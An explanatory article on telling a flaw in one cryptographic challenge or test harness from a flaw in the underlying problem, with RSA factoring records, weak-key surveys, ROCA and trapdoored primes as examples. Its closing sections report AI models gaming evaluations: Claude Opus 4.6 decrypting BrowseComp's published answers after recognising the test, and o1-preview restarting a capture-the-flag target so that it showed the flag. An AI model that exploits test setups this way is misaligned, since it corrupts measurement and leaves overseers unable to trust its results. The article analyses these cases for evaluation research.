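# Broken challenges: telling a flaw in one instance from a flaw in the underlying problem

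## What a solved cryptographic challenge can show

A cryptographic challenge is a specific instance of a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard, published for anyone to solve. The best-known collection dates from 1991, when RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash prizes to anyone who found the primes. While a challenge remains unsolved, people who rely on the underlying problem gain some confidence that it is hard. When one is solved, they have to work out whether the problem is easier than they thought or that particular challenge was badly made.

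Tests of a solver's ability raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone asks a solver, human or AI, to forge a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. The solver receives only the matching public key. The person setting the task assumes it is impossible, and perhaps only wants to see whether the solver will admit defeat. Yet the solver submits a signature that the checking program accepts. The solver may have found new mathematics. But the secret key may also have come from a faulty random number generator, been short enough to find by trial and error, or been left in a file the solver could read. The checking program may have a bug, or the signature design may have a flaw unrelated to the underlying mathematical problem. Depending on the cause, the remedy could range from generating a new key to replacing the cryptography in every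 system that relies on that problem.

### From the problem to the harness

RSA, the public-key system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, illustrates every layer at which something can go wrong. It is based on a *problem*, a mathematical task with infinitely many instances of growing size. In RSA, the task is to find two primes given their product N. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in microseconds, but no publicly known method recovers them from the product in any practical time. The *assumption* is that no efficient method can factor randomly drawn products of this kind, except with negligible probability.

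A *scheme* is a cryptographic design whose security is meant to rest on an assumption. In the simplest RSA signature scheme, the owner of a key picks two primes p and q, publishes N = pq and an exponent e, and uses p and q to compute a private exponent d that undoes e. The signature on a message m, written as a number below N, is s = m^d mod N (the remainder when m^d is divided by N). Anyone can verify it by checking that s^e mod N equals m. Anyone who factors N can compute d and sign any message, but it is not known whether breaking RSA requires factoring N. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* points out that there may be a way to break RSA without factoring. RSA therefore needs a stronger assumption than the hardness of factoring.

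A *parameter set* fixes the sizes of the numbers, such as N. Current practice is to use an N of at least 2,048 bits, about 617 decimal digits. A 64-bit N would be an example of *toy parameters*, since any laptop can factor it immediately. An *implementation* is code that carries out the scheme, including the random number generator that supplies p and q. A *challenge instance* is a single puzzle that somebody publishes or sets, such as RSA-260, a 260-digit number from RSA Security's list. The *harness* is the test software that gives out the puzzle, stores the secrets and checks the answer.

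A flaw in one of these layers can break the layers built on it, but not the ones beneath it. A fast enough factoring method would break every RSA scheme in every implementation, but a bug in one program doesn't make factoring any easier.

### What an assumption claims

Cryptographers state the factoring assumption as follows. For every efficient algorithm A there is a negligible function ε such that, for every size n,

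$$\Pr\big[\,N \leftarrow \mathrm{Gen}(n) \;:\; A(N) \text{ is a prime factor of } N\,\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon(n).$$

Gen(n) draws two random primes of n/2 bits each and multiplies them. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The words "for every" include algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, so decades of failed attacks can support the assumption but never prove it.

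The probability is over the random choice of N and any coin tosses inside A. The assumption is therefore about typical instances, and some instances can still be easy. For example, if p and q are very close together, a search near the square root of N finds them quickly, but honest key generation almost never produces such a pair.

"Negligible" means that ε(n) is eventually smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c. Guessing a random number of n/2 bits succeeds with a probability of around 2^(−n/2), which is negligible, and the chance of success remains negligible after n³ guesses. An algorithm that factored one key in a million at every size would refute the assumption, even though it would leave the other 999,999 unfactored.

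### A program that prints the answer

The formula cannot contain a particular number, because for any given composite number there is an efficient program that factors it. For RSA-260, one such program simply prints the 130 digits of one prime factor. It is correct and finishes in microseconds. In the mathematical sense, this program existed as soon as RSA-260 did, although people did not know which digits to type. The sentence "no efficient program factors RSA-260" was therefore false from the start, so finding the factor could not be what made it false.

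Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, worked out this argument for hash functions, which turn inputs of any length into outputs of a fixed number of bits. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. There are more inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints a stored collision. Rogaway concluded that when people call a function collision-resistant, they mean that no human being knows such a program, which is awkward to express mathematically. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same point about the function SHA512 and gives the usual remedy, which is to define a whole family of functions, indexed by a key, and give the attacking program a random key as its input. The program would then need a stored answer for every key. For RSA at 2,048 bits there are more than 2^2000 possible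 products, too many for any table. However, Pomcor's *Mapping a Formal Definition of Collision Resistance to Existing Implementations* observes that definitions in which the key grows without limit require functions that nobody can build.

Another of Rogaway's objections to the remedy was that NIST, the US standards agency, never said it had drawn its hash function SHA-1 at random from a family. SHA-1 contains a fixed starting constant that one could regard as a key, but he thought any method of constructing collisions for that constant would probably work for other constants too. Such a method is evidence about the underlying problem if it works on instances its inventor has never seen, whereas a single printed collision applies to only one function.

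RSA-260 is an unusually clear example of a solution that could be checked without revealing how it was found. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on the social network X and said it divided RSA-260. Anyone could confirm this with a single division, but the digits didn't show whether Lu had a new algorithm, a leaked list of primes or a very large computing budget. Lu's own explanation was "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* supposed that Lu had tried primes at random, which cannot be right, since there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length. Lu published the method six days after posting the answer.

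### What a method can exploit

Once the method is known, one can ask what it depends on. An *artifact-level flaw* is a weakness of one instance, implementation or harness that a correctly made replacement would not have. For example, if a broken random number generator produces primes that an attacker can guess, the attacker can recover the owner's private key, but generating a new key with a working generator removes the weakness.

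A *scheme-level flaw* is a weakness in a design that remains in every correct implementation, even though the broader problem may still be hard. The simple signature scheme described above has one. If s₁ and s₂ are valid signatures on m₁ and m₂, then s₁s₂ mod N equals (m₁m₂)^d mod N, a valid signature on m₁m₂, which the owner never signed. This forgery works at every key size and does not require factoring N. Cryptographers call this scheme "textbook" RSA. To destroy the multiplicative structure, most deployed designs hash the message and add padding (extra data in a prescribed format) before applying the private exponent.

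Some services still use textbook RSA, and in September 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published a much stronger attack on it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attacker must first get a device that holds the private key to process billions of numbers of the attacker's choosing. After that, an attack on a 2,048-bit key takes about 2^90 operations instead of 2^112. Padding is the standard defense, but in November AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, showed that a weak form, fixed padding, gives no protection once the attacker controls about half of the signed block. According to the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), forging a signature under a 1,024-bit key this way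 took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. Both attacks reproduce the effect of the private key without factoring N, so factoring is as hard as before.

A *problem-level flaw* is a method that solves honest instances of the problem faster than the assumption allows. An *honest instance* is one drawn exactly as the specification prescribes, with good randomness and no hidden help. Business Standard's *Explained* made the same qualification when it looked into rumors in late November 2026 that an AI laboratory had broken RSA, writing that conventional computers have no known practical way to factor a "properly generated" 2,048-bit key. Around 1990 mathematicians made a problem-level advance in factoring by developing the number field sieve. Its running time grows more slowly than that of any earlier general method, and recommended key sizes had to account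 for it. A problem-level flaw can exist without endangering any key in use. For example, IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* calculates that an algorithm needing n^10 steps to factor an n-bit key, which would refute the assumption outright, would take 41 million years on a 2,048-bit key at 10^18 operations per second.

### Paying the expected price

Lu factored RSA-260 using the *generic attack* rather than any of these flaws. The generic attack is the best known method that uses no special weakness in its target. For a good cipher with a k-bit key, it tries all 2^k keys. For a hash function with n output bits, it computes about 2^(n/2) outputs, until two match. For factoring, it is the number field sieve.

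The sieve looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. If x is not ±y modulo N, then x − y shares a factor with N. With N = 91, for instance, 10² and 3² both leave remainder 9, and 10 − 3 = 7 divides 91. For large N nobody finds such a pair directly, so the sieve first collects a vast number of partial relations and then uses linear algebra to combine them into squares. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu's computation gathered 8.3 billion distinct relations and reduced them to a matrix with 656 million rows. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu priced at about $414,000. AI coding agents helped write and tune the code, but the algorithm was already known.

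Mathematicians expect the running time of the sieve to be

$$\exp\!\Big((1.923+o(1))\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\Big),$$

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as N grows. Without that term, the formula puts the cost of a 250-digit number at 2.7 times that of a 240-digit one, and experience agrees. RSA-240 took about 1,000 years of computing on a single processor core, in the record that Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm*, described. RSA-250 took the same team 2,700 core-years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). For the step to 260 digits the formula gives a factor of 2.6, and Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, told Scientific American to expect roughly three.

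The formula gives a well-supported expected time, but its derivation relies on unproved hypotheses. In November 2026 Google published a paper by its agent system Cogentic with a claimed proof, without such hypotheses, that factoring is possible in a time with the exponent 1/3. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the previous proved bound, from 1992, has the exponent 1/2. Outside experts had not yet examined the new argument, and Google had not yet released the files for checking it by computer. Even if the proof is correct, it makes no key weaker, because cryptographers already chose key sizes based on the expected time.

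They usually express such figures in *bits of security*, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best attack needs. A system with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 steps to break. John D. Cook puts an 862-bit RSA key, the size of RSA-260, at about 74 bits and a 2,048-bit key at about 107, so the larger key takes about ten billion times as much work to break. (Other conventions give 112 for the larger key, which is the source of the 2^112 above.) Engineering gains look modest on this scale. Lu estimated that the new code cut the work of sieving tenfold in practice, which is a little over three bits.

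A challenge broken with the predicted amount of computation reveals no flaw at any layer, but it calibrates the formula. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, called regular records necessary for updating recommended key sizes. The amount of computation can also hint at the method when a report omits it. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* mentions an 896-bit RSA challenge that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, broke in September 2026 with help from the company's model Claude, in about ten days on thousands of chips. At Lu's rate, the sieve would need about 13,000 GPU-days for a number of that size. Weis's computation used at least that much, so its size doesn't suggest a shortcut.

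### The transfer test

The *transfer test* shows whether an attack that has succeeded once also works on fresh, honestly generated, full-size instances in an independent implementation. It consists of five checks.

1. Fresh randomness. Someone other than the solver generates new instances with a good random source, after the solver has settled on a method. This rules out guessable keys, stored answers and an original puzzle that happened to be weak. One new instance is not enough, because the assumption concerns a probability. Success on every key in a batch would be decisive, and success on one in a thousand would still be alarming.

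2. Full size. The instances use the parameters proposed or used for real security. This rules out exhaustive search on toy parameters, and also *scaling artifacts*, weaknesses that appear only because someone shrank the scheme in order to study it. Many serious attacks are too expensive to run at full size (2^90 operations is out of reach for almost everyone). Their inventors have to time them at several smaller sizes and argue from the trend, which is weaker evidence. When an attack runs in hours, anyone can execute the code and watch it recover keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2026, while a speedup that exists only on paper needs experts to go through the analysis.

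3. Independent implementation. A second team writes the scheme from its specification, without reusing the first team's code. If the attack stops working, it exploited a bug, such as a verification routine that accepts malformed signatures.

4. No leaked information. The solver gets what the specification grants an attacker and nothing more. This rules out private keys in readable files and answers in log files. The specification decides what counts as a leak: billions of replies from a signing device are fair material for an attack on a service that answers such requests, and would be a leak in a test that promised the solver only a public key.

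5. Comparison with the best generic attack. This rules out brute expense that passes for insight. The comparison has to be like with like, in memory and hardware and also in the number of targets. DeepMind's agents, for example, found a way to factor many 1,024-bit keys together that lowers the average cost of each further key thirtyfold, by the account in *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*. That is worth about five bits to someone who attacks a large collection of keys. Someone who wants a single key gains nothing from it.

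An attack that depends on bad randomness, small size, faulty code or a leak has exposed an artifact of the instance, and neither refutes nor confirms the underlying assumption. An attack that passes all five checks has found a flaw in the scheme or in the problem. To learn which, one can test the method on the problem alone. For RSA, that means giving it random products of two primes, without access to a signing device, and seeing whether it factors them. The attacks on textbook RSA and on fixed padding do not. Such a test requires puzzles that a tester can generate and answers they can check, which some assumptions do not offer. The computer scientist Moni Naor classified assumptions along these lines.

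A tester does not always need to see the method. Rogaway distinguished knowing an algorithm from possessing "effective means", such as a sealed device whose workings nobody understands. If a solver returned the factors of every fresh 2,048-bit N within a day, and the tester had excluded leaks, the results would refute the assumption that factoring such numbers is infeasible, even if the solver never explained the method.

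On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made the most consequential recent claim, announcing that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics", which would rule out an artifact, but they did not name the affected systems and they withheld the methods. Outsiders have no attack to rerun and no answers to fresh challenges, so they cannot establish whether the flaw lies in a scheme or in a problem. A few days earlier, IlSoftware.it had written that declaring RSA broken would require a proof that others can verify, a working implementation, and reproducible measurements on numbers of the size that real keys use.

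## RSA keys broken by bad random numbers

In 2012 two independent teams each factored more than ten thousand RSA keys, although nobody had improved the known factoring methods. In *Public Keys*, Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues collected 11.7 million public keys from the web. About half came from certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity, and the rest from users of the encryption program PGP. The team factored 12,934 of the 6,386,984 distinct RSA moduli in the collection, or 0.2 percent (a modulus is the public product N = pq).

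In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) scanned the whole public internet and gathered 5.8 million certificates from servers that use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and 6.2 million keys from servers that use SSH, a protocol for remote login. Combining these with an older public collection gave them 11,170,883 distinct moduli, and they factored 16,717 of them. The broken keys protected 64,081 TLS servers (0.50 percent of those scanned) and 2,459 SSH servers (0.03 percent).

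Nearly all the moduli that Lenstra's team factored, 12,720 of them, had 1,024 bits, the most common size at the time. The largest RSA modulus publicly factored until then had 768 bits, and factoring it had taken many computers years. Lenstra and colleagues wrote that factoring one 1,024-bit modulus "would be historic".

### Finding a shared prime

Both teams relied on the fact that some keys had a prime in common. Suppose one device publishes the modulus 10403 and another publishes 10807. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of the two numbers by repeated division with remainder:

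- 10807 = 1 × 10403 + 404
- 10403 = 25 × 404 + 303
- 404 = 1 × 303 + 101
- 303 = 3 × 101 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 101, so 101 divides both moduli. Dividing each modulus by 101 gives 10403 = 101 × 103 and 10807 = 101 × 107, and both private keys can be computed from these factors. The method scales very well, and Heninger and colleagues needed only about 15 microseconds for two 1,024-bit moduli. But it requires a pair of moduli, so someone who has just one of the two keys learns nothing from it.

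Eleven million moduli form about 6 × 10^13 pairs, which would take 30 years at that speed. The team instead used an algorithm by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, now usually called batch GCD. It multiplies all the moduli together into one enormous number P, and then computes for each modulus N_i

$$z_i = P \bmod N_i^2, \qquad g_i = \gcd(N_i,\; z_i/N_i).$$

Taking the remainder of P modulo N_i² and then dividing by N_i gives the product of all the other moduli, reduced modulo N_i. The calculation uses N_i² because N_i divides P, so the remainder modulo N_i would be zero. If g_i is greater than 1, N_i shares a prime with some other key in the collection.

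The arithmetic can still be done by hand with a third modulus, 12317 = 109 × 113. The product of the other two moduli, 10807 × 12317, leaves a remainder of 3434 when divided by 10403, and the GCD of 10403 and 3434 is 101. For 12317, the same calculation gives 1 because 12317 shares no prime factor with the other two moduli.

The algorithm saves work by ordering its operations so that most of the arithmetic involves numbers much smaller than P. It multiplies the moduli in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on up to P. It then works back down the same tree, taking remainders at each step. The computation took 5.5 hours on one processor core, or 1.3 hours and about $5 on a rented machine with sixteen. The team's slides, *Factoring 1024-bit RSA* (2012), are written in the style of a record announcement and compare its hour and a half with the two years that the 768-bit record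 had taken.

### How devices came to choose the same prime

Nearly all the broken keys belonged to routers, firewalls, remote-management cards and similar devices. These devices typically generate their keys automatically when first switched on. This requires *entropy*, unpredictable data that the operating system collects from events such as keystrokes and disk timings. A new router has no keyboard and often no disk, so it may have collected almost no entropy when it generates its keys.

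The Linux random number source /dev/urandom returned output even when it had received no entropy. Heninger and colleagues disabled the entropy sources that a cheap device would lack and booted a computer 1,000 times. The output was entirely predictable at the point where the SSH server would normally start. Even on a typical server, /dev/urandom received no fresh entropy until 66 seconds after startup, long after the SSH server had read from it.

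This explains why two devices might generate identical keys, but not why they would share one prime and differ in the other. The researchers found a likely cause in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL mixed the current time, in whole seconds, into its internal state whenever it drew random numbers. Two devices that started in the same state would find the same p. If the clock then moved to the next second while they were searching for q, small differences in speed made the new time enter the calculation at different points, so the devices found different values of q. The team tested this by generating 14 million keys under controlled conditions. No keys shared a prime when both searches finished within one second, but keys with a shared prime appeared abruptly once the search for q ran into the next second.

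Lenstra's team found a different pattern in the worst case, where all 36 possible products of nine primes were in use as moduli. The team could explain this only by very poor seeding of the random number generator or by "intentional malfeasance". Heninger's team found the same pattern on 576 of IBM's remote-management cards and related devices, which apparently chose every key from a list of nine primes.

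### Why honest keys do not share primes

The transfer test begins with fresh, honestly generated keys, and it is easy to estimate how the GCD attack would do on them. A 1,024-bit modulus is the product of two 512-bit primes. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln(x) numbers near x is prime, so the number of 512-bit primes is roughly

$$\frac{2^{511}}{\ln 2^{512}} \approx \frac{6.7 \times 10^{153}}{355} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{151}.$$

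Eleven million moduli contain about 22 million primes, which form 2.5 × 10^14 pairs. If every device chose its primes at random, the expected number of matching pairs would be 2.5 × 10^14 divided by 1.9 × 10^151, or about 10^−137. Even ten billion people with a billion keys each would almost certainly produce no match. The attack therefore fails on keys whose primes were chosen at random, and its success on 16,717 others is evidence about how devices generated those keys, not about the difficulty of factoring.

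The same reasoning suggests how little randomness the devices had. Lenstra and colleagues guessed, with admittedly vague arguments, that some had used about 32 bits of entropy. That allows about four billion starting states, so a repetition becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 devices. An earlier bug in the Debian version of Linux was worse. For two years, until a researcher noticed it in 2008, it restricted OpenSSL to 294,912 possible keys of each size, few enough for an attacker to list them all.

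The two teams disagreed about what this implied for RSA. In the first version of their paper, *Ron was wrong, Whit is right* (2012), Lenstra's team concluded that RSA was significantly riskier in practice than systems based on the work of Whitfield Diffie, because an RSA key needs two secret primes and the others need one secret number. Heninger's team replied with evidence about DSA, a signature scheme of the second kind. A DSA signature on a message m includes a number

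$$s = k^{-1}\,(H(m) + x r) \bmod q,$$

where x is the private key, H(m) is the hash of the message, and r comes from a random number k that the signer must choose afresh every time. If a device uses the same k for two messages, anyone can subtract one equation from the other, solve for k, and then calculate x. The team obtained DSA private keys for 105,728 SSH servers in this way, about forty times as many as it did by factoring RSA keys. A perfectly generated DSA key is lost as soon as the device signs with bad randomness.

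Heninger's team concluded that the fundamental problem was "an implementational issue rather than a cryptographic one", which makes it an artifact-level flaw. But designers can make a scheme less vulnerable to damage when randomness fails. For example, a program can derive k partly from the message, so that different messages never use the same k. Dropbear, a small SSH server common on such devices, already contained code for this, but its developers had disabled it by default.

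### Full-size keys from a special pool

Key generation can also go wrong when the random number generator works perfectly. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described a flaw in a software library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied for its smartcards and security chips. It became known as ROCA, from the initials of the paper's title. The researchers could not see the library's code, but they generated many keys on the cards and noticed that the primes had unusual statistics. Every prime had the form

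$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M),$$

where M is the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 × ...) and only k and a vary from key to key. The researchers thought that the purpose was probably speed. A number of this form is never divisible by the small primes in M, so the chip wastes less time on candidates that turn out not to be prime.

For example, if M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. For 512-bit keys, the library used an M that allowed about 2^62 remainders instead of 2^216. As a result, a 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of entropy, when it should have had almost 256.

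The attack combines this with a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith developed in the 1990s, which quickly calculates the rest of a prime factor once half of its bits are known. The attacker guesses a, which fixes the remainder of p modulo M, and uses Coppersmith's method to look for k. There are far too many values of a to try, but M contains more information than the method needs. The attacker can replace M with a smaller divisor M′ that has far fewer possible remainders. For a 2,048-bit key this reduces the number of guesses from about 2^255 to 2^34, at a fifth of a second each. The researchers estimated these worst-case times on one processor core, with an average of half as much:

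| Key size | Worst case |
|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10^25 years |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 × 10^9 years |

Since the guesses can run in parallel, 141 core-years of computation is manageable for an organization with a few thousand cores. The 4,096-bit keys are much weaker than the 3,072-bit ones. The library used the same M for 3,072 bits as for 2,048, which left the attacker little to discard, but it used an M twice as long for the largest keys, which left much more. Longer keys always take more work to factor with the number field sieve, so when a longer key is easier to break, that is a strong sign that the attack depends on how the keys were generated.

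ROCA passes more of the transfer test than the shared primes do. It works on single, full-size keys, and a new key from the same chip would be just as weak, however good the chip's random numbers. It fails on keys from an independent implementation. The weak primes leave a fingerprint in the public modulus that anyone can detect within microseconds. Nemec and colleagues found it in all of 3 million keys from the Infineon library and in none of a million keys from OpenSSL. A tester who had only Infineon cards might have concluded that 2,048-bit RSA itself was broken.

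### A prime with a hidden trapdoor

The weakness in ROCA was accidental, but a person who publishes a challenge could also build one in on purpose. Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) did this for the discrete logarithm problem in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*. The problem is to find x given a prime p, a number g and the remainder when g^x is divided by p. DSA and the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a secret key both rely on this being hard. The prime p is public, and many users can share it.

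An adapted version of the number field sieve also solves this problem. It uses two polynomials f and g that have a common root modulo p to produce many numbers, and keeps those that factor into small primes. If the polynomials have small coefficients, the numbers are smaller and factor this way more often. Nobody knows how to find exceptionally good polynomials for an arbitrary p, but they exist for some special primes, and the constant 1.923 in the sieve's running time then falls to about 1.526.

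In 1992 the mathematician Daniel Gordon pointed out that someone could choose the polynomials first and calculate p from them. For example, suppose f = x² + 1 and g = 5x − 2. The root of g is 2/5, and multiplying f(2/5) by 5² gives 2² + 5² = 29, which is prime. Modulo 29, 2/5 equals 12, which is also a root of f because 12² + 1 = 145 is a multiple of 29. Someone given only 29 could find these polynomials by searching, but the researchers used an f of degree six, from a set of more than 2^80 candidates, and a g with two 51-digit coefficients. The resulting 1,024-bit prime looks random, and the researchers knew of no practical way to detect the trapdoor.

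Making the prime took 12 core-hours. Exploiting it took about 400 core-years over two months, after which any individual logarithm modulo p took 80 minutes. The same year, a record computation for an ordinary 768-bit prime took about 5,000 core-years. The comparison isn't exact, because the record used faster software and a kind of prime that makes part of the work harder. After allowing for such differences, Fried and colleagues estimated an advantage of around a factor of eight to ten, even though their prime was 256 bits longer.

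If the owner of such a prime published it as a challenge and later announced the solution, outsiders would see an apparently random, full-size instance solved with a fraction of the expected computation. Solving further logarithms modulo the same p would strengthen the false impression of a general break. The owner would fail only when somebody else chose a new prime. This deception is even easier with RSA, because whoever makes the modulus can keep the factors. A publisher can remove the suspicion by deriving the prime from a published seed, which is one of several ways to prove that it was generated honestly. The US standard for DSA recommended this but made publishing the seed optional, and many widely used primes have no published seed.

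Trapdoors are less dangerous in larger primes. Breaking a trapdoored 2,048-bit prime would be about as hard as breaking an ordinary 1,340-bit one, and would take 6.4 billion core-years. The researchers also searched more than two million primes in use for badly hidden trapdoors and found none, although the search would have missed a carefully hidden one. They did find servers using primes whose special form was obvious, including a 512-bit prime that they broke in under four hours on 1,288 cores.

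### Practical harm and mathematical significance

One might object that the distinction between a bad key and a bad problem is academic, because flaws in real keys are the ones that hurt people. Slashdot's *99.8% Security For Real-World Public Keys* (2012) quotes the security researcher Dan Kaminsky arguing, in response to Lenstra's paper, that key management "utterly dominated" the choice of cipher as a source of risk. The record supports him. Anyone who repeated the 2012 surveys could impersonate tens of thousands of servers. By its discoverers' estimate, ROCA affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards and passports. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* lists Microsoft, Google and HP among the companies that had to issue updates.

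Conversely, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm could leave every RSA key in use safe, as in the n^10 example earlier. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) traces the November rumors about RSA to a comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had heard that OpenAI or Anthropic had such an algorithm. He later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation.

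Kaminsky's point and the mathematical one are compatible because they address different questions. The harm depends on who uses the affected keys and what the keys protect, which varied widely even among the 2012 failures. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes the broken keys as typically for "your home router, not for your bank", and only two of the factored TLS certificates had ever been signed by an authority that browsers trust. But *Anomalous keys in Tor relays* (2017) reports that the same researchers broke 184 of more than two million keys in Taiwan's national database of citizens' certificates, and these came from government-issued cards.

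Replacing RSA with another scheme would be expensive for the owner of a weak key and might not help, since a device without entropy would generate weak keys for the new scheme too.

### Weak keys in recent surveys

Linux developers fixed the startup problem after the 2012 disclosures, but four years later *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, found that many manufacturers and owners had never updated their devices. A later survey, *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, reported that 1 in 172 of 75 million RSA keys collected from the internet shared a prime with another. In a sample of 100 million certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, the public registers of certificates that authorities issue, only five had keys that did. The survey attributed the difference overwhelmingly to cheap connected devices. SandboxAQ's *Surveying public keys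 used on the Internet* applied batch GCD to millions of keys and broke only those left over from the Debian bug.

By 2026 the known failures were rare and came from identifiable products. *DROIDCCT* (2026) tested 505 million RSA keys from Android devices and found 94 weak ones. Eight came from a chip that produced corrupted keys, whose factors were not prime. The other 86, whose primes had mostly zero bits, came from devices with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware. *DNSSEC scans for insecure keys* (Böck, 2026) announced regular checks of the keys that protect internet domain names. The checks use Böck's open-source tool badkeys, which looks for ROCA, the Debian bug and other known weaknesses.

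Böck's collection of keys also led to the discovery of a new kind of weak key. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes moduli with blocks of zeros at regular intervals. The numbers 10403 and 10807 happen to have the same defect in decimal form. In base 100, the digits of 10403 are 1, 4 and 3, so it is the value of x² + 4x + 3 at x = 100. That polynomial factors as (x + 1)(x + 3), which gives 101 × 103 without a second key. Computers factor polynomials quickly even when the corresponding numbers are far too large for the sieve. The researchers recovered 603 RSA private keys and 74 DSA keys from internet scans. They traced one of the two main patterns to a programming error in the file transfer program CompleteFTP, which produced weak keys from December 2016 to December 2023. They have not found the source of the other.

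## Secrets left within reach of the solver

The weak keys in the 2012 surveys were broken because outsiders could calculate them. An attacker can also obtain a long, perfectly random key if its owner leaves it in a readable file or a device leaks it during use. The attacker then follows the same procedure as the legitimate user.

Some leaks reveal only part of a key. If the best attack on a cipher tries all 2^k keys, an attacker who has learned ℓ bits of one key from another source has only 2^(k−ℓ) left to try. With 100 bits of a 128-bit key known, about 268 million candidates remain, and a laptop can try them all within a minute. The cipher still has 128 bits of security for everyone whose key has not leaked. An RSA key can be recovered from a smaller fraction of its secret bits, since Coppersmith's method can factor the modulus given half the bits of one prime.

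### Deciphering with a published key

BrowseComp tests how well AI models find obscure facts on the web. Its 1,266 answers are public in encrypted form, along with the means to decrypt them, because anyone who runs the test has to be able to grade it. The encryption keeps the answers out of ordinary search results, but anyone who looks for the key can decrypt them.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had deciphered the answers to a test it was taking. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model did this on two of the 1,266 problems, after working out that it was being tested and identifying which test it was. In one case it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more problems and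 failed. Anthropic did not regard this as a security problem, because nobody had restricted the model's searches.

The word "cracked" in that headline is misleading. A cipher consists of an encryption procedure E and a decryption procedure D such that, for every key k and message m,

$$D_k(E_k(m)) = m.$$

Successful decryption with the right key shows only that the cipher works as intended. Even the one-time pad, which is provably unbreakable if the sender uses each key only once, can be decrypted by anyone who has the key. To encipher the digit 7, the sender adds a secret random digit, say 5, and keeps the last digit of the sum, 2. Someone who sees only the 2 learns nothing about the message, because every digit from 0 to 9 is as likely as it was before. Someone who also has the 5 can subtract it and read the message. Decryption with the key always succeeds, whether the cipher is excellent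 or worthless, so success is not evidence for either.

The leak did affect what BrowseComp was supposed to measure. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two corrections. In the multi-agent run, where one copy of the model hands out work to others, an improved detection program flagged 11 unintended solutions. At least nine of these must have come from leaks other than the enciphered file. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. Losing the other three lowered the score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In the best single-agent run, the program flagged three unintended solutions, which Anthropic marked wrong without a second attempt, lowering the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

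If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong as well, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94 percent. The rerun is a small version of the transfer test, with separate results for the model and the cipher. The model kept most of its research ability once the leaks were closed, although a second attempt can also succeed by luck. The "attack" on the cipher no longer worked, because it had consisted entirely of using the key.

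Answers also leak when nothing is encrypted. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran web-searching agents on six sets of medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums reproduce widely. On one set, MedMCQA, their main agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. It correctly answered 97.5 percent of the largest group of these, which had 324 questions, compared with 84.4 percent of the 934 questions for which its searches found only sites that host such tests. The researchers estimated that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent. Their comparison assumes that the groups of questions were equally hard, which may not be true, since widely copied questions could also be easier. Rerunning the same questions with the leaking pages blocked avoids that assumption.

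### Shortcuts in hacking exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver must break into a computer system and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. The Decoder and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an impossible test* reported on one such exercise, which OpenAI described in September 2024. A misconfiguration had taken the target offline, and OpenAI's model o1-preview started a modified copy of it that displayed the flag. If OpenAI closed that route, none of the solution would still work, because the model had never faced the intended puzzle.

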